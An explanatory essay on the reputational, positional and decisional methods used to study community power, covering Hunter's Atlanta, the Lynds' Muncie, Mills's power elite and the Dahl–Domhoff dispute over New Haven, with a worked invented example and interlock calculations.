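# Reputational, positional and decisional methods for studying who has power

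## The question of who runs a city, and three ways to answer it

Community power is the ability of people or groups to shape the public decisions of a town or city, such as where a road goes, which school closes or what gets built downtown. In the 1950s American sociologists and political scientists began to disagree about who held it, and the controversy lasted at least a quarter of a century, according to the encyclopedia article *Community Power Studies*. Much of the disagreement was about evidence. Researchers using the reputational method asked well-placed residents who was powerful. Those using the positional method looked up who held the leading offices and directorships, and those using the decisional method reconstructed particular decisions to see whose proposals had won.

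The political scientist Robert Dahl opens *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of New Haven, Connecticut, with the best-known wording of the question that the researchers shared: where nearly every adult may vote, but wealth, knowledge, social position and access to officials are unequal, "who actually governs?" In 1957 New Haven's fifty largest property owners, most of them companies, made up less than one-sixteenth of one per cent of the taxpayers but held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's real estate. In 1949 one family in forty had an income of $10,000 or more, while over one in five had less than $1,000. Yet two parties contested the city's elections, and the count was honest apart from some manipulation of absentee ballots.

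Dahl listed the existing answers to the question of who governs: competing parties, with the consent of the voters who choose between them; interest groups; a social and economic elite behind a democratic façade; a skilled politician who uses all of these for his own purposes; or a rootless mass together with the leaders who cater to it. He remarked that a person with only a superficial knowledge of New Haven could argue persuasively for any of them. If a city's daily life can be made to fit any theory, researchers need a method that could also produce evidence against the theory they prefer.

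### Elite theorists and pluralists

Two of these answers came to dominate the debate. Elite theorists held that a small, connected group controls a city's important decisions. *Community Power Studies* outlines their reasoning that elected officials cannot govern without the cooperation of people who control investment and large organisations, so elections are not central to government. Pluralists held that influence is spread over different groups and varies from issue to issue. In their view, votes can offset money, and most people care intensely about only a few matters, so people who are influential on one issue have little influence on others.

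Dahl asked whether people with more of one resource, such as wealth, also have more of the others, such as office, education and social standing. If they do, a single group has the means to prevail on most issues, but if one group has the money and another has the votes, neither can simply impose its will.

Pluralists and their critics could both be right about the same city, though they often argued as if their positions were exact opposites. Pluralists could show that no clique ruled the city, while their critics could show that its poorer residents had almost no say.

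The labels caused trouble too. Nelson Polsby, who worked with Dahl on the New Haven research, said the other side believed that an upper class rules local life and that political and civic leaders are subordinate to it. *Neo-Pluralism*, a later article that defends class analysis, objects that Polsby mixed claims about elites with claims about classes. The objection is fair, because a handful of officials from modest families could dominate a town without being its upper class. The word "elitist" also suggested approval of elites. G. William Domhoff, a sociologist and long-standing critic of Dahl, protests in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* that the leading American writers on local and national elites wanted more equality, unlike the European theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto, who thought elites inevitable. Domhoff is a party to the dispute, but he is right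 about the word. Here, "elite theorist" means only someone who finds power concentrated.

### Muncie before the debate

Both camps looked back to an older pair of books. For the first, *Middletown* (1929), Robert and Helen Lynd studied Muncie, Indiana, in the mid-1920s and used the title as the city's pseudonym. They studied the town as an anthropologist might study a remote society, sorting its life into six activities, from getting a living to taking part in community affairs. According to Jensen's *The Lynds Revisited*, five investigators put in fifty months there, attending meetings and talking to residents. The Lynds divided the town into a business class and a working class, which in practice meant people with white-collar jobs and people with blue-collar jobs. They paid little attention to power. Mark Smith, in *Lynd, Robert and Helen*, reports that they came to recognise this as an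 omission, and that most American social scientists of the time shared it.

Robert Lynd went back in June 1935 and stayed three months. The resulting book, *Middletown in Transition* (1937), analyses the "X family", a pseudonym for the Balls, who made glass jars for home canning and prospered in the Depression while other firms failed. According to Paul Murray's encyclopedia entry on the book, the family directly employed about 10 per cent of the town's workers and supported many of its leading institutions. Smith adds that the Balls bought up bankrupt local industries, gave heavily to charity and controlled both political parties.

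A payroll or the purchase of a factory leaves a record, but control of the parties is an inference about who would give way to whom, and the fieldwork behind it was limited. Murray notes that the second study was short of time and money and depended more on local "informed sources". Jensen, a severe critic, puts its research time at a tenth of the first study's. The investigators had questioned workers' wives instead of the workers in the 1920s, and in 1935 they did not interview the wives either. The first study also left out Muncie's Black residents, and the investigators had chosen the town partly because it had so few immigrants.

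Muncie nonetheless presented most of the puzzles that later researchers argued over. The Lynds described a second very rich family, "Y", that stayed out of civic affairs, so even by their account wealth alone did not identify the town's rulers. Workers seldom voiced grievances openly, and a review of the book in VQR, a literary quarterly, noted the lack of local labour leaders who might have given them a strategy. A researcher who looked at who won open conflicts would have had little to record. Polsby, in *Power in Middletown* (1960), saw striking similarities between the Lynds' treatment of power and the newest community studies, and separated what the Lynds thought ought to be true of power from what they thought was true. Dahl also placed the Lynds at the head of the line of work he was challenging.

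### Three methods and their indicators

The reputational method identifies the powerful by asking informants whom they consider powerful. Rice (1982), in *Who Rules in Local Communities*, distinguishes two versions. In a one-step study, the informants' list of leaders is the result. In a two-step study, a panel of judges or another group then chooses the top leaders from that list. The sociologist Floyd Hunter used the two-step version in Atlanta, in the study that set off the debate. Domhoff sums up what the method measures as "who stands out?", meaning who receives the most nominations.

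The positional method identifies the powerful by the offices, directorships and memberships they hold. It needs no interviews: the researcher works from public records of who sits on which council, board or commission, and then looks into the backgrounds of those people. The sociologist C. Wright Mills used it to describe a national elite. Domhoff's question here is "who sits?", and it concerns groups more than individuals. The test is whether a group is over-represented, which a simple ratio can express:

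over-representation = (the group's share of the positions) ÷ (its share of the population)

A value of 1 means that the group holds as many positions as would be expected for its size, and a value of 10 means that it holds ten times as many.

The decisional method identifies the powerful by reconstructing particular decisions and recording who initiated, blocked or won them. In Rice's account, which draws on the political scientist William Schultze, Dahl applied it in New Haven by selecting key issues, dividing the handling of each into stages, and observing what people actually did at every stage. The method corresponds to the question "who wins?", which Domhoff defines as who has the final say, by proposing or vetoing changes, on a variety of issues.

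Domhoff calls all three answers indicators of power. Researchers can observe and count each indicator, but they have to infer power from it because nobody observes power directly.

### A bypass for Alderford

An invented case shows how much the signs of power can differ. Alderford, a town of 20,000 adults, must decide whether its new bypass will run north across farmland or south along the river. At first, six of the nine council members favour the northern route. After four months of hearings, three of them change their minds, and the council adopts the southern route by six votes to three.

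A researcher using the reputational method interviews thirty informants, among them clergy, editors and the heads of civic associations, and asks each to name the most powerful people in town. Twenty-four name Arthur Crane, who owns the department store and raised the money for the hospital twenty years ago. Nobody else gets more than fifteen nominations.

A second researcher lists the 80 seats on the town's ten leading bodies, including the council, the planning commission, the chamber of commerce and the boards of both banks. Helen Brandt, a lawyer, holds five, more than anyone else. Owners of large tracts of land, including Brandt, make up 1 per cent of adults but hold 16 of the 80 seats, or 20 per cent, so they are over-represented by a factor of 20. By the positional method, Brandt is the leading individual and large landowners are the over-represented group.

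The decisional researcher reads the minutes and letters and talks to everyone who took part. The county engineer drew up the two routes. Brandt attended every hearing as a member of the planning commission and argued for the northern route. Joan Pike, a schoolteacher with no seat on any of the ten bodies and no nominations, organised the farm tenants, collected 900 signatures and met the three councillors who later switched. Her side was losing at the start but eventually won, so the researcher's answer to "who wins?" for this decision is Pike.

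The three researchers named three different people, and none of them miscounted. Crane did receive 24 nominations, Brandt does hold five seats, and the council did adopt the route that Pike wanted. The answers differ because the researchers measured different things over different periods. Crane's reputation rests on two decades in town affairs and perhaps on a hospital he is no longer involved with. Brandt's seats show what she is in a position to do on any subject that comes up. Pike won on one issue in one spring, and she may never attend another meeting. If the researcher had chosen the siting of a bank or a shopping centre instead of a road, the decisional method might have identified Brandt.

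### Resources, reputation, participation and effect

Four facts about a person underlie the disagreement over Alderford: whether they have resources, whether they are thought powerful, whether they take part in a decision, and whether they change its outcome. The community power debate often did not distinguish between these.

Resources are whatever a person could use to get their way, such as money, land, votes, office, expertise or free time. A person can leave them unused, as the Y family did in Muncie. The positional method records one kind of resource, formal position, but does not directly measure its use.

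Rice reproduces a list of objections to the reputational method by the sociologists Michael Aiken and Paul Mott. The first is that the method measures opinions about power rather than power itself. This is correct but incomplete. William Gamson, who studied 54 New England communities, replied that a reputation helps its owner to persuade people, so it is a resource in its own right, and a fairly stable one. If Alderford's councillors believe that Crane can ruin a project, they may consult him first, which makes the belief partly true. Even so, 24 nominations cannot show whether any councillor consulted him first about the bypass.

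Participation is easier to document than influence, so researchers can be tempted to use it as a substitute. According to Rice, the major assumption of the decisional approach is that participation in decisions leads to leadership. Brandt's case shows the weakness of that assumption, because she attended more hearings than Pike did and got nothing she asked for.

Most people take power over a decision to mean changing its outcome. This is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires a comparison with something that did not happen. Pike changed the outcome only if the council would have chosen the northern route without her. Suppose the state highway department had privately told the three councillors that it would pay only for the southern route. Pike would still have taken part and been on the winning side, but her campaign would have made no difference. Conversely, if the engineer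 never drew a third route because it would have crossed Crane's land and Crane was sure to object, then Crane shaped the result without attending a hearing or writing a letter.

The same test applies to studies that find an elite. Two political scientists, Victor Jones and Herbert Kaufman, objected that Hunter had not shown that Atlanta would have run any differently without the people he identified as its leaders. A decisional study avoids this objection only if the researcher can say what each participant wanted beforehand and what would probably have happened if that person had not taken part.

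The question of who has power also arises when AI systems are used in decisions, because an official may have the formal authority to decide while a system's recommendation determines what the official does. Checking who signed a decision, or asking staff who is in charge, cannot by itself show whether the outcome depended on the official's judgement or the recommendation.

### From 1953 to the present

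Hunter's *Community Power Structure* appeared in 1953, Mills's *The Power Elite* in 1956 and Dahl's *Who Governs?* in 1961. Other researchers soon applied the methods elsewhere or combined them. A 1963 study of Dallas used all three, and M. Kent Jennings published a new study of Atlanta in 1964. Charles Heilmann's master's thesis of the same year, *Community power structure*, devoted a chapter each to position, reputation and decisions in El Dorado, Kansas. In 1970 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz published *Power and Poverty*, about demands that never reach the point of decision. By 1972 Willis Hawley and James Svara had compiled a bibliography with abstracts of more than 300 articles.

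Later in the 1970s several researchers returned to the original towns. Domhoff began collecting new interviews and archival files on New Haven. Theodore Caplow and two colleagues repeated the Lynds' work in Muncie, and Carrolyle Frank, in *Who Governed Middletown?* (1979), examined power there in the 1930s. In 1976 Harvey Molotch had proposed that researchers look at cities as "growth machines", run by people who gain when land becomes more valuable. During the 1980s researchers turned to urban regimes, the lasting, informal arrangements between public and private bodies that give a city the capacity to carry out policies. Clarence Stone published his book on Atlanta's regime in 1989. Twenty years later, in *Through A Glass Darkly*, Stone and Whelan (2009) looked back on the pluralists' part in founding the study of urban politics. By the 2020s researchers in public administration were running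 experiments in which officials received an algorithm's recommendation before they decided a case.

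## Atlanta in 1950: asking informants who has power

Floyd Hunter, a social worker from Kentucky, ran a neighbourhood club for underprivileged boys in Atlanta after the Second World War. Domhoff's *Atlanta* recounts that Hunter's employers fired him in 1948 for letting Henry Wallace, the Progressive Party's presidential candidate, use their building to speak against segregation. Hunter was running for Congress for the same party. He then began graduate study in sociology at the University of North Carolina and returned to Atlanta for his dissertation research. His book, *Community Power Structure* (1953), calls the city "Regional City", but everyone knew it was Atlanta.

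Hunter begins the book by observing that policies on important local matters seemed to appear suddenly, and that most citizens did not know who had thought of them or who was behind them. If the decisive conversations took place before any public body met, they would not be in the minutes, so he had to ask people who were likely to know.

### From 175 names to 40 leaders

Hunter looked for powerful people in four fields: business, government, civic affairs and "society", meaning the prominent and wealthy. The Chamber of Commerce listed business leaders for him, the League of Women Voters listed officials, the Community Council listed civic leaders, and journalists and other civic figures supplied the society names. The lists contained 175 names in total.

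A panel of judges then shortened the lists. Domhoff counts 14 judges and describes them as well-informed, mostly upper-middle-class professionals, while Erickson counts six in *The Reputational Technique in a Cross-Community Perspective*, a 1961 doctoral thesis. According to Scott (2012), in *Studying Power*, the judges had to pick a top ten in each field, and Hunter kept the 40 people with the most votes. The total of 40 therefore came from the design, which had ten places in each of four fields, and does not measure how many people ran Atlanta. By Erickson's count, 23 of the 40 were in commerce, finance or industry, six in the professions, five in "society and wealth", four in government and two in labour unions.

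After collecting names from informants, Hunter had judges who knew the city vote on them. The judges could strike out chairmen who appeared on an organisation's list of leaders but whom nobody consulted. They could vote only for people already listed, however, so they could not correct omissions from the first step.

Hunter had a partial check on such gaps. He interviewed 27 of the 40 and asked, among other things, how well they knew the others on the list and who the city's most important leaders were, leaving them free to name anyone. Only five people from outside the list received four or more nominations, and Hunter added them. Domhoff complains that critics overlook this check, and it does count against the idea that the list determined the answers. But the judges had picked all the interviewees, so a powerful group that did not mix with them could still have escaped notice.

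The 40 included no Black residents. Scott reports that the panel was supposed to be representative in religion, sex, age and ethnicity, though Hunter did not try to include occupations outside business and the professions. Hunter thought his informants had been unwilling or unable to recognise the Black residents who did hold power. He therefore interviewed 34 leaders of the Black community in a parallel study, and also 14 planners and welfare workers who advised the city as experts. More generally, Scott argues that a reputational researcher must decide whether to measure the opinion of a whole city or of one class or ethnic group within it. Hunter's main list comes closer to the opinion of Atlanta's white middle class.

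### Crowds, clubs and a plan for downtown

Most of Hunter's informants believed that a few people held power in Atlanta, chiefly the owners, top executives and lawyers of the biggest banks, department stores and other businesses. These leaders lived in the same neighbourhood, belonged to the same clubs and sat on one another's boards. They had definite views about which of them were gaining or losing influence.

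Hunter used the interviews to reconstruct how a policy came about. It usually began among friends at lunch or in a social club, after they had been reading the newspapers and talking to their hired experts. If they liked an idea, they tried it out on people from other business circles and changed it where necessary. It might then go to the "49 Club" or the "101 Club", private discussion groups that drew on several parts of the leadership. Next, its backers might form a committee, consider which organisations to bring in and who should front the public campaign, and plant a background story in a newspaper. The Chamber of Commerce or a civic organisation did not officially propose the policy until everything seemed settled and, in Hunter's view, it only had to be carried out.

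Before an idea was officially proposed, its backers could quietly drop it, and Hunter notes that they often did when they expected resistance from voluntary associations or the general public. This complicates the picture of a ruling group, because people could help stop a proposal they had never heard of if the leaders expected them to oppose it.

Hunter wrote "I doubt seriously that power forms a single pyramid", though critics often said he had found one with a few men at the top. He saw several pyramids, or overlapping "crowds", within the downtown business community. The bankers might lead on one issue and the utility executives on another. Yet he also wrote of a "top group of the power hierarchy", drawn largely from businessmen, whose policies a lower-level bureaucracy carried out. Erickson, a defender of the method, took Hunter to mean that a handful of people acted together and made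 the key decisions easily. Hunter's statements are compatible if the crowds shared an outlook and took turns leading. Power would still be concentrated, but with more room for rivalry than in the critics' version.

Hunter asked 26 top leaders to name the two major issues or projects before the community. Twenty-three named a plan for growth drawn up by the Central Atlanta Improvement Association, a downtown business group. Nine named the business community's Traffic and Safety Council's scheme for new highways in and out of the city. Every other subject received fewer than five mentions. Of the 14 professionals, four named the growth plan, four named housing and slum improvement, and three named race relations. Black leaders thought the main issues were better schools and better housing. When Hunter asked again in 1970, the top leaders talked about rapid transit, a new airport and a downtown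 sports and convention centre, while Black leaders named housing and employment.

These answers are more trustworthy than the rankings, because people know their own priorities better than they know who is powerful. They show that the leaders reputed to be most powerful and the leaders of Black Atlanta had different agendas, but not whose agenda the city followed.

### Where the list stops

Political scientists soon attacked the procedure. Herbert Kaufman and Victor Jones argued in 1954 that Hunter had assumed that an elite existed when he asked who its members were and how they operated. A procedure that always ends with 40 names will produce a top group in any city, even one where power is widely spread. According to Rice, Nelson Polsby asked how many "top leaders" there were, what separated them from the rest, and how Hunter could know that the judges shared a standard and were right.

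The critics were correct about the number. Hunter had limited time and money, and he presented the 40 as a representative sample of people near the centre of power, not a complete list. Scott finds this unsatisfactory too, because Hunter chose an arbitrary subset and then claimed it was typical of a larger group.

The sociologist Charles Bonjean shared several of these worries and used a revised procedure in Burlington, North Carolina. Once he had a list of leaders, he asked everyone on it to choose and rank the most influential. He claimed that this removed the arbitrary cut-off and made errors less likely. It also let him compare different leaders' rankings. In this research, an "influential" is anyone whom informants name as powerful. Preston, Spiekerman and Guseman (1972), in *The Identification of Leadership in Two Texas Communities*, explain that key influentials rank a "concealed"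 leader higher than lesser influentials do, and rank a "symbolic" leader lower. They found few of either kind in two small towns with very different populations and economies. A similar study, *Visible, Symbolic, and Concealed Leaders in a Kentucky County*, found leaders who were more visible than those in Burlington and two other communities, and more firmly rooted in public office.

Bonjean's comparison helps address another complaint, that informants merely repeat what they have read in the newspapers. If everyone did so, insiders and outsiders would produce much the same ranking, and no concealed leaders would turn up. Where few turn up, as in Texas, the result is harder to interpret, because power may have been visible there or everyone may have relied on the same publicity. Ranking also does not entirely solve the cut-off problem, because somebody still has to decide which names go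 on the list.

Erickson describes research by two sociologists, Schulze and Blumberg, that provides some evidence on whether judges share a standard. In a town the sociologists called Cibola, the heads of voluntary associations, the heads of the largest firms and banks, and the reputed leaders themselves all named substantially the same people as the most influential, so the choice of panel made little difference there. This answers Polsby's doubt about consistency, but all three panels could still have been mistaken.

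### Opinion taken for power

Raymond Wolfinger, another political scientist who had worked on New Haven, made the broadest criticism in 1960. He thought ordinary citizens were unreliable sources, that respondents and researchers might mean different things by power, and that the method's findings were "often invalidated and never confirmed". Dahl had complained in 1958 that Hunter had not seriously tried to test his main hypothesis on a range of specific cases.

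William D'Antonio and Eugene Erickson replied that the critics had not proved their own case empirically. They held that the technique did seem to measure general influence in a community, that it was highly reliable, and that nobody should be surprised if influential people also had high status. The last point is reasonable, since money and social standing can help people get their way. Reliability is weaker support for the technique, because results can be consistent and still wrong. Informants may, for example, consistently overrate a town's oldest families.

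Whom Hunter's informants named as leader depended on how he worded the question. A majority told him that the most important leader in Atlanta was the chairman of Coca-Cola, who was worth more than $100 million. But when he asked who ought to lead a new committee on policy, 21 of the 27 chose the head of the local electricity company, Georgia Power & Light. The Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national affairs, including Dwight Eisenhower's presidential campaign, and left most local matters to his vice-presidents and lawyers. The informants evidently distinguished between how much influence a man had and how much work he would do.

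Gamson (1966), in *Reputation and resources in community politics*, defended the method but conceded part of the case against it. Wolfinger had called for its decent burial, and Gamson suggested a "decent convalescence" instead. In the passages that Rice quotes, Gamson holds that researchers ask about reputation simply to find out who has it, because it is a resource that carries over from one issue to another. A respected banker can support a school bond or a hospital drive as well as a bank merger, whereas a seat on the school board is of little use outside the schools. Gamson wanted the method judged by how well it measured reputation rather than by its connection with influence in practice.

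Gamson's defence is persuasive, but it changes what Hunter could claim. On this view, the 40 people had a reputation that could help them persuade others, and a researcher still has to find out when they used it and whether it worked. The votes of a panel of professionals are evidence of that reputation only if mayors, councillors and bankers saw the city as the panel did.

### One reputation for every issue

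Wolfinger also objected that a single ranking hides the scope of a person's power. A school superintendent may have great influence over schools and none over highways, but an informant who has just read about a fight over the schools may put the superintendent near the top of a general list.

Erickson tested this claim in San Diego, El Paso, Tucson and Las Cruces, and in the Mexican border cities of Ciudad Juárez and Tijuana. He interviewed between 22 and 42 influentials in each city. He asked them to pick a group, acceptable to nearly everyone, to decide on a major hospital project. Later in the interview, they chose the ten people with the most influence in community affairs generally. Erickson then compared the ten or so people chosen most often on each question. In San Diego, nine of the ten people chosen most often for the hospital project were also among the general leaders, but in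 Tucson only four of ten were. Across the six cities, 40 of 67 were.

In every city, the overlap was far greater than chance would produce, but this does not justify Erickson's conclusion that the criticism was invalid. Both questions called for opinions, and the same people answered both, so a respondent could have given the same few famous names twice. Nobody reconstructed a real decision about a hospital to see who had shaped it. Also, 27 of the 67 people whom the respondents wanted for the hospital were not among the top general leaders, so many of them may have been specialists.

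The evidence from El Paso is mixed. In 1954 and 1955 researchers asked separately who was most influential in politics and in business. Respondents named 70 people, 30 for politics and 51 for business, with only 11 on both lists. This looks like the specialisation that pluralists expected. In 1958 Erickson obtained a general ranking and compared it with the earlier ones for 34 people. General reputation in 1958 had a correlation of 0.58 with earlier reputation in business and 0.30 with earlier reputation in politics, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Together, the earlier scores accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the later one.

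Reputations in El Paso lasted at least three years, and business counted for more than politics in making a person "influential in general". The results somewhat overstate this stability because Erickson left out people who had retired from public life and those who received votes in only one of the two studies. He also cites Olmsted's earlier finding that the panels of knowledgeable citizens named in 1943 and 1949 differed substantially.

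### Acquaintances and allies

Even an accurate list of powerful people does not describe a power structure. Wolfinger pointed out that the names alone do not show whether the people are allies or enemies. Hunter also asked the leaders about their dealings with one another. According to Scott, he drew simple diagrams of their contacts and concluded from them that the leaders formed cliques. So Hunter did not just assume cohesion, but his evidence for it was indirect, because two bankers who lunch together every week may still want the new highway in different places.

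The agreement about the downtown plan is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Hunter had asked which issues were major, and a businessman who opposed the plan might have named it too. Erickson was more careful on this point. He argued that El Paso had a recognisable set of influentials over time, but expressly left open whether they acted together or as individuals.

### Jennings goes back to Atlanta

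M. Kent Jennings, then a graduate student in political science, repeated the nominations in Atlanta and compared them with what people had done. He published the results in *Community Influentials* (1964). According to figures Domhoff extracted from the book, the main study produced 57 of the 59 names that a pilot study had found, including 23 of Hunter's top 27. Jennings then looked at several issue areas, the fields of policy from which a researcher picks decisions to study. Most of the people informants considered influential had exercised influence in at least one area. Those with the highest reputations also tended to do more and appeared to have more effect. Jennings concluded that the technique was "neither so infallible as its supporters claim nor so misleading as its attackers insist". He judged that it measured more than popularity or social status, and that it located "people of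 consequence in community decision making".

Wolfinger could no longer say that nobody had confirmed the findings of a reputational study. Yet Rice reports that Jennings found pluralism where Hunter had found elitism, and according to Domhoff, Polsby used the book as evidence that Hunter was wrong. Some of the results support that reading. A person with influence in "one or more" issue areas may be a specialist, as pluralists would expect. Jennings also identified a group of "economic dominants" who ran the largest economic units. They were local manufacturers and the managers of national companies' branch plants. Most of the reputed influentials did not belong to this group, so an economic elite did not seem to be governing the city.

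Domhoff answers that Jennings was looking for the wrong economic elite. The owners of a local bank or department store have far more at stake in the price of land in central Atlanta than a branch manager of a national manufacturer, who has little. In Domhoff's view, these owners belong to a growth coalition, an alliance of landowners, businesses and officials who gain from more intensive use of a city's land. The figures partly support him. About 30 per cent of the reputed influentials were in commerce, 15 per cent in finance and 15 per cent in manufacturing. The economic dominants with a reputation for influence came mainly from locally owned, non-manufacturing firms in the central business district. Another 34 per cent of the influentials were in the professions or public administration, and Domhoff suspects that some of these were corporate lawyers. He could not check because Jennings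 would not send him the names.

The restudy, which Domhoff calls a "complete vindication" of Hunter, vindicates his method better than his theory. A second researcher asked similar questions and got most of the same names, so the reputations were widely shared and lasted for years. The evidence on issue areas shows that the people with these reputations were active and had some effect. Neither result shows how wide a range of issues any one of them was active in, or whether they won when other groups wanted something else, which is what the two camps disagreed about. Domhoff recalls that pluralists later argued instead that Southern cities, and Atlanta especially, were unique. In doing so, they more or less accepted Hunter's account of Atlanta.

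The method works best for finding people who have standing in a city but no public post. Only four of Hunter's 40 leaders were in government. In Cibola, Schulze and Blumberg compared the reputed leaders with several lists of people in leading positions, and never found more than four names in common. A researcher using those lists would have missed most of the reputed leaders. But Hunter could not learn from interviews about reputation whether the downtown plan would go ahead because business leaders wanted it, or whether the city would have adopted something similar without them. To find that out, a researcher would have to follow the plans through the mayor's office, the housing authority and the neighbourhoods that stood in the way, as Clarence Stone later did.

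## Company boards: inferring power from positions

Hunter's list depended on what people in Atlanta were willing to tell him, whereas another researcher can check a list of directorships and offices. C. Wright Mills made the best-known case for starting from such a list, though he was writing about the whole country. In *The Power Elite* (1956), he argued that national power had become concentrated in the large corporations, the executive branch of the federal government and the armed forces, and that the people at the top of all three were coming together as a single elite. He placed Congress and local interests at the "middle levels of power".

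Mills defined the powerful as those who can realise their will even if others resist it, and he thought nobody could keep this up without access to the command of a major institution. He argued that the hundred most powerful men in America would be powerless without their posts, staff, money and access to the media. For him, a list of the people in the top posts was therefore close to a list of the powerful. He also thought that being in a position to make a decision mattered more than whether these men made it, because their failure to act often has greater consequences than what they do.

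### What Mills inferred from careers

Mills studied the family backgrounds of the leading business executives of 1950. About 57 per cent were sons of businessmen, although only 8 per cent of working men were in business around 1900, when most of the executives were young. Businessmen's sons were therefore over-represented by a factor of about 7, by the ratio used earlier for Alderford's landowners. Sons of wage workers and lower white-collar employees made up 12 per cent of the executives, while almost 60 per cent of working men had such jobs, a ratio of about 0.2.

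Mills explicitly refused to conclude that such men must serve the interests of business families. He wrote that a man from a rich family may speak for the poor, and that a self-made man may work hard for the interests of people who inherited their wealth. A politician can represent a group without belonging to it or gaining from its policies, and some officials hold their posts because of what they know. He concluded that researchers must also analyse the decisions.

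Mills was similarly careful about interlocking directorates, the links between two organisations that arise when one person sits on both boards. Before the First World War, the Morgan banking interests held 341 directorships in 112 corporations. Mills believed that such links helped to unify the outlook of the propertied class, but his minimum inference was that they gave its members a convenient way to exchange views. Shared directors are neither necessary nor sufficient for companies to coordinate their policies.

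### From a list of seats to a network

The basic calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose Alderford has four companies with five directors between them. A 1 in the table means the person sits on that company's board.

| | County Bank | Savings Bank | Water Company | Crane's Store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Crane | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ellis | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moss | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
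| Hale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To turn this into a network of boards, the researcher compares the columns two at a time and counts the people who have a 1 in both. If a(p, i) is 1 when person p sits on board i, and 0 otherwise, then:

directors shared by i and j = the sum, over all people p, of a(p, i) × a(p, j)

| | County Bank | Savings Bank | Water Company | Crane's Store | Total connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
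| County Bank | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Savings Bank | 2 | – | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Water Company | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 2 |
| Crane's Store | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

The total for each row is the simplest measure of a board's centrality, or how well connected it is. The County Bank has the highest total, with four connections to three other boards. Two of those connections are to the Savings Bank, because Brandt and Ellis sit on both boards.

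The ranking is fragile, however. The Savings Bank has more connections per director than the County Bank (1.5 against 1.3), because it has two directors and the County Bank has three. Brandt accounts for three of the town's five links. If she retired and nobody took her seats, the County Bank would fall from four connections to two, and the Water Company would have none.

In real networks too, a company's centrality can depend on a few directors. *Interlocks and Interactions Among the Power Elite*, a study on Domhoff's Who Rules America? website, ranked 3M as the most central of the 500 largest American corporations in 2011–12. 3M was only 106th in size, but its 11 directors held 29 other directorships, and a few resignations could have moved it well down the ranking.

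People with many board seats matter so much because the links they create increase faster than the seats they hold. Chu and Davis (2016) explain in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* that five people with two seats each create five links between companies, while one person with five seats creates ten. In general, a person on n boards creates n(n − 1)/2 links.

### New Haven's firms in 1959

In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff applied this kind of analysis to the city Dahl had studied. He began with the 25 directors of the First New Haven National Bank, the largest bank in the city, and traced connections outwards through their other directorships. According to his supplement to the article, the network contained 416 people, 97 of whom lived outside the New Haven area. Only 96 of the 416 sat on two or more boards: 56 had two seats, 25 had three, and 15 had between four and seven.

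By the formula above, these 96 people created 286 links. The 15 with four or more seats made up less than 4 per cent of the people in the network but created 155 of the links, more than half.

The network included all five of the city's larger law firms and 54 of its large companies. Domhoff counts 60 large companies in the main article, based on assets of at least $1 million, but 69 in the supplement, based on a Dun and Bradstreet business directory for 1959. He does not explain the difference, so the network covered either 90 or 78 per cent of the large companies.

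The First New Haven National Bank had the most connections, with 52 connections to 28 organisations. The Connecticut Savings Bank came next with 43 connections to 22 organisations, ten of them through directors it shared with the First New Haven. The New Haven Water Company was third, with 27 connections to 15 organisations. Nine of the ten most connected organisations were banks or utilities, and the other was a law firm. Of the 33 largest industrial companies with headquarters in the area, 32 had at least one link to the network.

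Domhoff started his search with the bank, but he denies that this is why it came first. He is right if he followed every link to its end, because a search from any other company in a connected network would have found the same companies and counts. A more serious concern is that the bank had 25 directors, so it needed only about two outside seats per director to reach 52 connections. A fair ranking would have to allow for the size of the other boards.

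Domhoff also found that 11 Yale trustees, officers and professors had 15 connections to 13 local companies, and he uses this to dispute Dahl's view that the university was somewhat isolated in the city. Some of these connections are weak evidence. Four of the 11 people, who account for six of the connections, had the title "emeritus". A retired dean of engineering on the board of a savings bank may never have spoken there for Yale. The seat that the assistant to Yale's president held on the board of the First New Haven National Bank is stronger evidence.

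### Why Dahl found 24 names and Domhoff 56 per cent

Elite theorists expected a city's business leaders to also belong to its leading social circles, which would help them act together. Dahl tested this by comparing two lists of what he called notables. His social notables were 231 families who had attended the debutante ball at the New Haven Lawn Club in 1951, 1958 or 1959. His 238 economic notables were the heads of companies with the fifty highest property assessments, owners of property assessed at $250,000 or more, people who directed at least three sizeable firms, and every director of a New Haven bank. Only 24 people were on both lists, about 10 per cent of each. Dahl concluded that the city's most important business people were not part of its social elite.

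Still, an overlap of 24 names is far more than chance would produce. New Haven had about 160,000 residents, or perhaps 50,000 households, and two random lists of this length would have about one name in common. Although most of Dahl's economic notables were outside his social elite, the notables as a group were much more likely than other residents to belong to it.

Domhoff counted members of the Lawn Club, the New Haven Country Club and the Graduate Club, a men's club downtown, as the social elite. After allowing for overlapping memberships, he had about 1,350 families, nearly six times as many as Dahl. His business group was the 319 directors and law partners in his network who lived locally, and 56 per cent of them belonged to at least one of the clubs.

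Domhoff also tried his clubs on Dahl's own list of economic notables, which makes it possible to see how much each definition contributed.

| Business list | Test of social standing | Share who meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl's 238 economic notables | Dahl's debutante list | 10% (24 people) |
| Dahl's 238 economic notables | One of three clubs | 43% |
| Domhoff's 319 local directors and law partners | One of three clubs | 56% |
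| The 139 local business people on both business lists | One of three clubs | 70% |

Changing the social test alone raises the overlap from 10 to 43 per cent, and changing the business list as well adds another 13 points. Most of the disagreement is therefore about who belonged to the social elite, although part of the increase occurs because a longer list includes more people.

Domhoff has good reasons for distrusting the debutante lists. Some guests from 1951 may have retired or died by 1958, and others may have been out-of-town friends of the parents. Almost a third of the guests in 1958 and 1959 were Yale professors or administrators, who were unlikely to run businesses. The clubs include most of the people Dahl had in mind, since 70 per cent of the couples and individuals at those two balls belonged to at least one club. But business people also join country clubs to meet clients. Club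 membership may therefore partly measure success in business, in which case some overlap with a list of directors would result from the measure itself.

Domhoff objects that Dahl's business list included 22 directors of two small banks and 30 small business people and property owners, such as car dealers and motel owners. Of the 139 people on both business lists, 70 per cent were in a club. Subtracting those club members from the total for Dahl's list leaves about five among the other 99 people on it. The overall figure for Dahl's list therefore combines a group that mostly belonged to the clubs with one that was almost entirely outside them.

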